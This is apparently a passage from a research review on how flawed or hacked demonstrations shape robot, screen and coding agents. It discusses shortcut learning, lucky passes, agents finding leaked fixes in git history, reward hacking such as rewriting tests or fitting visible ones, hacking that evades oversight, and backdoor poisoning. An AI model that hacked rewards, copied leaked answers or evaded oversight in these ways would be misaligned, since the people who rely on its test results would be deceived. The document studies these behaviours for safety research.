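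The image-only policy also failed almost completely in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the real-world recordings the policy was trained on. The ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of attempts. The image-only policy's training loss was 0.13, about 60% higher than the 0.08 reached with instructions, so the instructions carried some information that the images lacked. *LangForce* nevertheless describes the two losses as comparable.

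The proposed remedy trains the model with and without access to the instruction, and rewards internal action representations that help to predict the instruction. This raised success in SimplerEnv by 11.3 points to 66.5%, with 2.3 points of the gain coming from a change to the network's design. The improvement on RoboCasa was smaller, from 47.8% to 52.6%, as expected for tasks that rarely depend on the instruction.

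### Tracing a visual cue through the network

A policy may follow a visual cue instead of its instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint LIBERO test on two tasks. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl associated with the viewpoint than to the one named in the instruction. This measure is more objective than the earlier human scoring.

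Models trained on the same demonstrations behaved very differently. With the largest difference in viewpoint, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of attempts, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it. When the researchers replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA, the shortcut often appeared. One replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, had the best general benchmark scores of the models they compared but produced a robot policy with many shortcuts.

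To see where the choice arises, Gerigk and colleagues examined the internal state h from which the model produces a movement. They compared it with two average states from training: c_task, from the task with the same instruction, and c_cue, from the task with the same viewpoint. Their "action margin" is

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

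The measure is negative if the state is closer to the instructed task and positive if it is closer to the task that the viewpoint suggests. It needs only the first image of each attempt, so the robot does not have to move. The measure ranked 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference in nearly the same order as the observed shortcut rate did (rank correlation 0.83).

The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction, one layer of the network at a time. In the early layers, visual information moved the internal state towards the cue in every model they examined. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction moved it back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this effect was weak or even reversed.

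Their training fix, task scrubbing, works like the adversary Wen and colleagues used against copied actions, except that a small classifier tries to identify the task from the visual features. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success, swapped viewpoints | Shortcut rate | Success, original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
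| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

SmolVLA's 10% before scrubbing shows that a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail. The average for π0.5 combines two training runs that lost the shortcut with one that still used it in about 90% of attempts.

After training with scrubbing, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues argue that these features kept changing during training, so the instruction was a more stable signal. Penalising attention to the image worked less well. By their internal measure, the instruction became the dominant influence in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of attempts.

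The remedy also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, one side always went with a green cup and the other with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background. In tests with these cues swapped, the remedy raised a SmolVLA variant's success rate from 0% to 100%, though there was only one training run per condition.

These results probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat. The researchers chose the strength of scrubbing separately for each model, partly based on success in the swapped condition, which a developer could not do without knowing which cue would change. Every experiment also involved just two tasks, and the method needs a task label for each demonstration.

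### When the instruction overrides vision

Chen and colleagues found the opposite shortcut in π0.5, where instructions could trigger familiar movements regardless of the scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested six models for both shortcuts on five LIBERO tasks, recording where the gripper first closed.

The first test swapped the requested object with another one. Five of the models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training, and π0.5 found the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. This test cannot distinguish a shortcut based on the scene from one based on the instruction, because both were paired with the old place in training.

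A second test kept the same scene but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including SmolVLA, went to the location used in the scene's original task, a behavior Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The other three (π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5) went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. This is an instruction shortcut, because the models followed the instruction to a remembered location.

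A different model relied on a shortcut in each of the two studies. When each task had a different viewpoint, π0 followed the image and SmolVLA did not. After training on LIBERO's standard tasks, SmolVLA followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction. Calling either model prone to shortcuts therefore makes little sense without naming the data.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether π0.5 had failed to locate the moved object or had located it without reaching for it. Inside the model, the words naming the object still directed attention to its new position. The instruction can affect the movement directly or through the image features, which combine the object's name with what the camera shows. The researchers blocked each route in turn. Their stricter count excluded places where another training task might have led the arm, leaving 29 successful reaches in 200 attempts.

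| Route blocked | Reaches to the moved object (of 200) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The route through the image helps the arm find the object, while the direct route pulls the arm back towards the object's old position. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Ordinary training doesn't favour either route, because both lead to the same place until someone moves the object.

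They turned this finding into a correction that needs no further training. Let v be the movement that the model predicts at each step of generating an action, v_g the part that disappears when the image features cannot use the object's name, and v_d the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The corrected movement is

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

With a = 5 and b = 1, the correction removes the direct effect and strengthens the visual one. In the suite where the released model had the most trouble with moved objects, the correction raised the reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and the task completion rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

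A different method, which strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, sometimes made the policy perform worse. It reduced reaches to a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, because it also strengthened the policy's tendency to reach for the old location. Strengthening the instruction's effect is therefore a poor remedy when the instruction itself is the misleading cue.

The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model had not learned to identify by name. For objects more than 30 cm from their training positions, it raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%, compared with 81% for a version given the true direction to the object.

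### Screen agents that copy a workflow

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can learn a related shortcut when they receive a demonstration as part of the task. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent that can follow a workflow, a list of steps drawn from a recording of someone doing the same task or a similar one. If the workflow matches the screen in every training example, the agent can predict the next action by copying the next step without checking the screen. It will then fail when a window has moved or an unexpected message appears.

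To prevent this, the developers mixed three kinds of training examples. In most, the workflow matched the screen. In the second kind, some steps did not match and the agent had to correct them. In the third, the workflow was irrelevant and the agent had to ignore it. The developers also left minor actions such as scrolling and closing pop-ups out of the workflows, so the agent could not simply copy even a matching one. In use, the agent receives the full list of steps, which the developers found worked better once it had learned to rely on the screen.

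On 33 long office tasks, a demonstration raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 other tasks, it raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%, although scores fell on four tasks, perhaps because the agent misapplied the demonstrated workflow or because the workflow conflicted with what was on the screen. The developers had chosen those 30 tasks because the agent failed them without a demonstration, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

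These comparisons measure the value of having a demonstration, but not how much the mismatched training examples contributed. Each demonstration also showed the exact task the agent had to do, so copying the steps would often have worked. Demonstrations of related but different tasks would be a harder test. *UI-Mate* provides 45 of these but leaves their systematic evaluation to future work.

### Shortcuts without demonstrations

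Agents trained without demonstrations can also learn shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most variations make a game easier by changing or removing one part, so a person who can play the original should do at least as well. People tested on the variations mostly kept or improved their scores, while agents trained by reinforcement learning often did much worse than on the original game.

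In Pong, an agent learned to follow the opponent's paddle. This works as long as the opponent tracks the ball, which it did throughout training. The agent had a correct reward and learned entirely from its own play, so neither a flawed reward nor a bad demonstration can explain the habit.

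## How much noise and repetition real trajectory collections contain

Most of the evidence about flaws in real demonstrations comes from coding agents, because developers have published large collections of these agents' trajectories. Researchers have counted weak successes, repeated attempts and leaked answers in them. These counts measure how common each flaw is, but only a training experiment can show whether an agent learns anything harmful from it.

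### How developers build a collection

For *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a typical collection through outcome filtering. They gathered 10,169 tasks from 2,531 software projects, each with a written issue, a copy of the project from before the fix, and tests. Several commercial models attempted the tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt. The team then filtered the attempts by test results and removed badly formatted runs, which left 8,209 trajectories for training.

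Many collections contain several attempts at each task. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 trajectories for 51,000 issues, or about five per issue. Of these trajectories, 155,000 passed. The table shows how passing runs accumulated in three of the task sets behind *SWE-Master*.

| Task set | Issues solved at least once | Passing trajectories | Passing trajectories per solved issue | Kept for training |
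|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 1,068 | 5,685 | 5.3 | 2,948 |
| SWE-rebench | 4,268 | 10,861 | 2.5 | 7,157 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,234 | 18,398 | 5.7 | 2,462 |

The developers discarded very long or malformed trajectories and all trajectories for issues that the teachers always solved. In R2E-Gym, these rules removed 87% of successful trajectories. Only about 5% of successful trajectories were too long, so most of those removed probably came from issues that the teachers always solved.

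Some collections also include failures. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) contains 207,489 trajectories, of which 65,244 resolved the issue, and *Sage-A1.5* (2026) adds a filtered selection of unresolved attempts to its successful ones. The share of flawed runs in one collection may therefore be a poor estimate of the share in another.

### Lucky passes

Sahoo and colleagues measured how common Lucky Passes are in 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. The runs were evaluations rather than training data, but developers collect demonstrations in much the same way.

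Their program first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges five other passing runs at the same task into a branching map of known solutions and compares the run with this map. Only 47 tasks had enough passing runs, which left 1,815 runs, including 1,136 passes. Each run receives a score from 0 to 100:

$$q=0.25C+0.25H+0.18S+0.12W+0.10A+0.10R$$

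All six components also run from 0 to 100. C is the share of the closest known solution's steps that appear in the run, and A measures how well the steps match the map in content and order. S is the share of the reference's phases that appear in the run, and W compares their order. H measures coherence, which falls when the agent returns to an earlier phase or blindly retries something. R is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A passing run is "Lucky" if it scores below 47, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Ideal" at 70 or above.

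This rule classified 122 of the passing runs (10.7%) as Lucky, 785 as Solid and 229 as Ideal. The Lucky rate varied between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A high pass rate did not guarantee a low Lucky rate, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its tasks but 18.7% of its passes were Lucky.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule. Components C, S, W and A account for 65 of the 100 points, and all measure resemblance to other passing runs, so an unusual but sound solution can score badly. Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 of the Lucky Passes as valid alternatives, and excluding these lowers the overall rate to 9.4%. When they rebuilt the references without runs from the model being scored, the rate was 8.3%. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, because they took it from a different scoring formula, for which it best separated passes from failures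 in a pilot of 278 runs.

Sahoo and colleagues sorted the Lucky Passes into five types.

| Type | Runs | Average length (steps) | Average wasted steps | Runs without any verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0 | 19 |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 17 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Different but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 2 |

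The "incomplete fix" label is uncertain because the program assigns it when a run has little in common with the reference, and nobody checked by hand whether the agent's code changes were incomplete. One task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues describe two of its passing runs as never editing the project's source code. If that is right, the tests can pass without a fix; otherwise, the program missed the edits.

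Ideal runs contained redundant steps more often than Lucky Passes did (57.2% versus 24.6%), probably because Ideal runs were longer and more thorough. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but they wasted 11.4 steps per instance in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in Ideal runs. About half of all passing runs contained redundant steps, and 46% contained blind retries. Removing the Lucky Passes from a collection would therefore leave most of the runs that contain waste.

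Sahoo and colleagues did not test whether these runs make worse demonstrations. They suggest fine-tuning the same model on equal numbers of high-scoring and randomly chosen passes, then comparing the results on new tasks.

### Faults and repetition within a run

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on web research agents, lists more basic faults that often appear in raw trajectories, even from strong models. The models repeat text within and across responses, get tool names wrong, write arguments that the software cannot read, call tools that do not exist, and fail to try again after an error. The developers removed these faults with fixed rules but do not report how common they were.

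*Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) gives a rough figure for coding agents. A teacher model attempted 5,704 code-restructuring tasks, and 4,889 of its runs passed. The developers then filtered out runs with excessive repetition, garbled text, incomplete responses or a malformed structure, which left 4,572. The filter removed 6.5% of the passing runs, but it also rejected non-English characters, so some runs may have been removed for harmless reasons.

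Studies that count repeated text find much more repetition. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 41.75% of the observations in coding-agent trajectories shared lines with another observation in the same run. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports waste in almost all of the 100 trajectories its researchers read from an agent that ranked first on SWE-bench Verified. The waste included long build messages, repeated code and the contents of files that turned out to be irrelevant.

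We can learn little about bad demonstrations from these figures, because both studies aimed to shorten the text an agent has to process. An agent often has to open several files to find the faulty one, so text that later proves useless can come from a sensible action. Observations usually don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to imitate the actions that produced the repeated text, including any unnecessary rereading of a file, but not the text itself.

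### Repeated attempts at the same issue

*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) measured how much separate attempts at the same issue repeat each other. The model GLM-5.1 attempted each of 300 issues five times. With one attempt per issue, it solved 58.4 issues on average. A second attempt added 13.1, and the third, fourth and fifth added 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4, for a total of 88.

Of these 88 issues, GLM-5.1 solved 37 in all five attempts and 51 in only some. The 37 easy issues therefore produced five passing trajectories each, or 185 of the 292 in total. If developers kept every pass, 63% of the demonstrations would come from 12% of all the issues.

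To measure repetition more directly, Li and colleagues compared the files that the attempts edited. When all five attempts succeeded, a single attempt edited an average of 90.0% of the files that the five edited between them. The figure was 73.2% when only some attempts succeeded and 80.1% when all failed. For the issues that GLM-5.1 never solved, they also divided the number of files that two attempts both edited by the number that at least one of them edited. This overlap averaged 0.841. It was 1 for 93 of the 198 issues where they could calculate it, which means the sets of edited files were identical.

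Editing the same file is a coarse sign of repetition. Many bugs can only sensibly be fixed in one place, so successful attempts should edit the same file. Two attempts can also find that file in different ways and change it differently. The overlap among failures is more informative because it shows that extra attempts seldom led the agent to look elsewhere, though the agent may have found the right file each time and made the wrong change.

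Li and colleagues then built a system that used the first five attempts to choose where a new attempt should compare two possible next actions. A model fine-tuned on 1,500 of these guided trajectories, including failures, solved 65.7% of the tasks in a multilingual benchmark, compared with 63.3% after training on 1,500 independent attempts. The system also kept whichever action worked out better, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. Without the earlier attempts, the system still produced more successful trajectories than independent sampling, but the model trained on its trajectories scored only 63.4%. Even the benefit of using earlier attempts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

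### Answers left in a project's history

A more serious flaw is that some coding tasks may let the agent copy the answer. Most real tasks are issues that someone has already fixed. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix, but the project's stored history may still contain later versions, where the agent can find the fix.

Stricter tests would not catch this, because the copied fix is correct. The trajectory is still a bad demonstration, since it teaches the learner to look for an existing answer, which does not help with a bug nobody has fixed.

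*SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that the teacher model used to collect demonstrations sometimes looked through a project's history or future changes to find the answer. It therefore restricts the history that the agent can see. For artificial bugs, it deletes the history completely, because the history still contains the working code from before the bug was added.

*SWE-Master* instead blocked two commands that display the history, both while collecting demonstrations and during reinforcement learning. An agent that tried either command received a warning. When the block was lifted for a test on SWE-bench Verified, the fine-tuned model tried to look up answers in 51 of the 500 tasks, and the model after reinforcement learning tried in 28. Lifting the block did not raise success rates, which went from 57.8% to 57.0% for the first model and from 61.4% to 58.4% for the second, differences that could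 be due to chance. *SWE-Master* suggests that the models had not learned to use the history effectively, because the block had kept successful examples out of their training.

Blocking commands leaves the answer in place, where an agent might reach it another way. Before each run, *Sage-A1.5* removed the stored data that exposed the fix, noting that resetting the visible files is not enough. It also audited the trajectories for signs that the agent saw the reference solution and used the results when selecting training data. *Open-SWE-Traces* scanned every command after collection and discarded trajectories that used the project's history in forbidden ways. Such a scan can also remove legitimate runs, since programmers often read a project's history to understand its code.

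The clearest figures on how often agents find leaked answers come from benchmark runs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares results on the public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, which exposed later changes, with results on a cleaned version. On the public version, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the actual fix in 4.67% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 5.33%. Cleaning lowered their success rates by 6.9 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively, while several other models showed no clear change. Opus 4.6's success rate fell by more than the share of tasks in which it opened the fix, so it may also have found answers in other ways, though some of the difference could be chance.

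The instructions also mattered. When researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the models' success rates were 17 and 21 points higher in the leaky version than in the clean one. A teacher's leak rate in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

Outcome filtering would make such runs more common in a training set, because an agent that has seen the fix is more likely to pass. Opus 4.6 solved 57.45% of the tasks in the leaky version. If it passed every task in which it opened the fix, those runs would make up about 8% of its successes. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, 1.2% of the traces from o4-mini were hacked.

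## Experiments with hacked demonstrations in the training data

Researchers can use the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues to measure how hacked demonstrations affect the models that learn from them. A model can pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing its target or rewriting the test itself. Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward only to evaluate the models.

### A few hacks among thousands of solutions

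The teacher model, o4-mini, produced about 16,000 traces, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 187 of these (roughly 1.2%) were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the whole collection for five passes. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding them for passing the test and formatting correctly.

For comparison, they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six became better at solving the puzzles, although they could have used the same loophole.

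Fine-tuning on the traces before reinforcement learning changed the outcome for several of those six. The models almost never hacked immediately after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable output and 85.0% when it sampled. Both models solved fewer puzzles legitimately as their hacking increased.

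Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed close to zero throughout, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in less than 20% of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that earlier training may explain why these models hacked less than others, but they did not test this. Size alone can't explain it, since Llama-3.1-8B is as large as the models that hacked most.

The demonstrations may also have influenced how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done in some of its traces. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle instead. These are different models, so the traces may not explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the smaller model on the traces and check whether it switches to rewriting the test.

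The best evidence that the hacked traces caused the hacking comes from an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the collection, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. The comparison covers only one model, but the two training sets differed by little more than 1% of their examples.

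Identifying those examples required the true reward. The researchers also tried to prevent hacking during reinforcement learning while leaving the hacked traces in the fine-tuning data. Adding a warning against editing the test brought the hacking rate below 20% but also hurt legitimate performance. The true reward settled near 0.4 with a mild warning and fell to zero with a strict one.

Reducing the reward for a hack by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 worked better. It also kept hacking below 20%, and the true reward continued to improve. A penalised hack still earned more than an honest failure but less than an honest success. Every hack in this environment changes something that should stay fixed, so software can detect hacks by comparing the files before and after, without solving the puzzle.

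### Hacking on other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The models were given up to three of the tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests were real attempts or were only fitted to those tests.

Before training, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions were hacks by this measure. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzles, 38% were. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on a harder set of LeetCode problems, at 10% to 14% after the full training.

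The models had mostly learned to rewrite the test in the puzzles, whereas on HumanEval they hacked by writing solutions that fitted only the visible cases. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy reward. Their penalty experiment supports this. Penalising hacks in the puzzles reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%, so practice on puzzles alone does not explain the increase.

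These rates depend on GPT-5-nano's judgement, which had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also provide little evidence about demonstrations, because that model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Running HumanEval on a model trained on the cleaned traces would show more directly how much the hacked traces contributed.

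### Training sets that deliberately teach hacking

The hacks in o4-mini's traces were accidental and rare. By contrast, Khalifa and colleagues describe the dataset in *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) as consisting mostly of deliberately selected hacks. The paper's main finding is that learning to hack harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour outside those tasks.

A related experiment tested whether models that learn hacks with minor consequences will also hack when the consequences are serious. The researchers used language models to write 8,993 artificial tasks. Each task described how a program would calculate the reward, listed the commands available to the agent, and stated that the behaviour needed for a hack was forbidden. In some tasks, a successful hack also had to escape detection.

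Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks where hacking would cause only minor harm. To maximize reward, the demonstrations hacked where a hack would work and behaved honestly where it would not. After this training, the rate of successful hacks rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight. When the training tasks had no oversight, the rate on tasks with oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. Training on tasks without oversight had no significant effect on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

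These increases are large, but only successful hacks counted, so some of the increase could come from greater skill at earning reward in these tasks rather than greater willingness to cause harm. All the tasks also had the same structure, and their prompts drew attention to the reward. Independent reviewers checked 25 of the tasks that were meant to be hackable and found 22 reliable. Problems in the other 12% would not explain an increase of 50 percentage points.

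An earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo found a smaller effect. Imitating high-scoring responses, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, made hacking 1.3 to 2.0 times as frequent on other datasets.

Experiments of this kind show that hacking can generalise when it is a large part of what the demonstrations teach, but they can't show how many accidental hacks a set of demonstrations can contain before they affect the model's behaviour. In the number puzzles, fine-tuning on the accidental hacks had almost no visible effect until reinforcement learning began, whereas the deliberate demonstrations changed GPT-4.1's behaviour without any reinforcement learning.

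### Honest answers from a model told to hack

Demonstrations may encourage hacking even if none of them contains a hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case. When prompted to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model hacked 28% of the time.

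The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and selected ones without hacks. A language model then checked the selection for remaining hacks, and the researchers also inspected the results. This left 146 demonstrations, each with some reasoning and an honest solution.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these demonstrations. When they kept the original prompt, the model hacked less often on new problems of the same kind. When they replaced it with a neutral prompt, so that the responses appeared to answer an ordinary request, the model hacked more often than it had before training. They call this change of prompt recontextualisation.

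Among other OpenAI models trained on the same demonstrations, recontextualisation increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, however, it led to more hacking than training with the original prompt. A plausible explanation is that the demonstrations taught the models both to think more about the tests and to give more honest final answers. The extra thinking could matter more in a model that seldom hacks, while the honest answers could matter more in one that hacks often.

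The reasoning in the demonstrations gives this explanation some support. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In one trace, the model saw that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered working around it, and then wrote a correct solution. But in a random sample of ten traces, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

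Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait through hidden statistical patterns that have no obvious connection to it. The researchers expected this to happen only if the two models shared the same base. The demonstrations came from GPT-4o-mini but also affected other models, so subliminal learning cannot explain the whole result. It may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

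The filter could also have missed some hacks. The researchers found and removed two or three that the automatic judge had overlooked. Three hacks among 146 demonstrations would be about 2%, a larger share than in the number puzzles, so a few more missed hacks could matter. However, the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model chose between an honest solution and a hack. That version did not need a judge, so missed hacks are an unlikely explanation.

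A reader of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that filtering also makes the training data differ from the test, because the test includes cases where the model would hack. Problems where the model tends to hack may be less likely to remain after filtering. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this difference, since most problems probably yield at least one honest solution. The difference also cannot explain why the neutral prompt led to more hacking than the original one, because both versions used the same filtered responses.

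The evidence therefore suggests that the reasoning is the main cause, but it comes from only one small family of coding tasks. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would be a stronger test. If hacking still increased, the solutions must carry some information about the prompt that produced them. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that both this experiment and one with rewritten reasoning would be valuable.

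They also report that recontextualised training on honest responses produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on responses that all contained hacks. This is less alarming than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking. A model trained that way can learn to hack when prompted to without becoming much more likely to hack otherwise.

### The share and the number of bad examples

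Adding clean demonstrations to a dataset without removing any hacks lowers the share of hacks but not their number. Whether this helps depends on whether the share or the number matters more. To find out, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, then fine-tuned three models on each set and applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the approximate hacking rates the models reached.

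| Model | 5% hacks (100 traces) | 10% or 20% hacks (200 or 400 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Hacking also began later with a 5% share of hacks than with higher shares, even in Llama-3.2-3B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks caused the differences. But the size of the training set was fixed at 2,000, so doubling the share of hacks also doubled their number, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It shows only that the size of the training set did not cause the differences.

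The 20% set also needed 400 hacked traces, about twice as many as the original collection contained, so it must have included repeated hacks or hacks from another source. If it repeated them, the models were trained on more hacked traces but few new examples of hacking.

Another comparison in the same work supports the importance of the share of hacks. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original collection, which contained about 187 hacks (1.2% of traces), but about 80% of the time after training on a collection with only 100 hacks (5% of traces). However, the original collection was almost eight times larger, so the amount of fine-tuning probably differed as well.

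The strongest evidence that the number of bad examples matters comes from data poisoning, where an attacker deliberately adds bad examples to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. This creates a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

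The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with about 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

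Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Souly and colleagues because their own models were substantially smaller. That explanation does not fit, since their comparison of shares used models with about 3 billion parameters, while Souly and colleagues tested models with 600 million and 2 billion.

The relation between the clean and the bad examples is a better explanation. Let c be a cue that the model can recognise, such as a trigger phrase. If the demonstrations with this cue differ in no other useful way, the policy with the lowest behaviour-cloning loss hacks at the rate found among them:

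$$\pi^*(\text{hack}\mid c)=\frac{n_{\text{hack}}(c)}{n_{\text{hack}}(c)+n_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

Here the two n's count the hacked and clean demonstrations that contain the cue. In a backdoor attack, no clean example contains the trigger, so the formula gives 100% regardless of the amount of other data. The model still needs enough bad examples to learn the connection, which would explain why the number of bad examples matters. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, the number of harmful requests without the trigger always equalled the number with it. The data they varied was unrelated to harmful requests, so there was little reason to expect it to weaken the backdoor.

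The clean traces in the number puzzles answer the same kind of request as the hacked ones. If nothing distinguishes the two in advance, adding clean traces lowers the hacking rate we would expect the model to imitate. But o4-mini hacked when it could not find a solution, so being stuck could act as a natural trigger for hacking. Suppose o4-mini got stuck in 250 of the 15,599 traces and hacked in 187 of those. A model that recognised when it was stuck would then learn to hack in about 75% of such cases, even though hacks made up 1.2% of all traces.

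The models hacked very rarely right after fine-tuning, which suggests that they had not fully learned this rule, since small models probably get stuck more often than o4-mini. The overall share of hacked demonstrations may therefore have determined how often they hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. This training compared groups of eight attempts at each puzzle. If a model hacks in 1.2% of attempts, about 9% of groups contain at least one hack, and at 5%, about 34% do. With a higher share, more groups would contain a hack that could be rewarded early in training, which fits the earlier rise in hacking in the runs with 10% and 20% hacks.

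Behaviours that are rare in the demonstrations can still spread during reinforcement learning. In one environment described in *SimHack* (2026), most solutions that passed only the example tests were simply incorrect, and clear attempts to fit those tests were much rarer. Fitting the tests nevertheless became the dominant behaviour during reinforcement learning. Counting all flawed demonstrations together may therefore give a poor estimate of the risk.

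Diluting bad examples can also make their effect harder to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

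With ordinary prompts, misaligned answers remained below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The rates were much higher when a prompt resembled the insecure training examples by asking for the answer as a Python string. With these prompts, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% at 20% insecure code. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%, so the larger share of insecure code had little effect on GPT-4o. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

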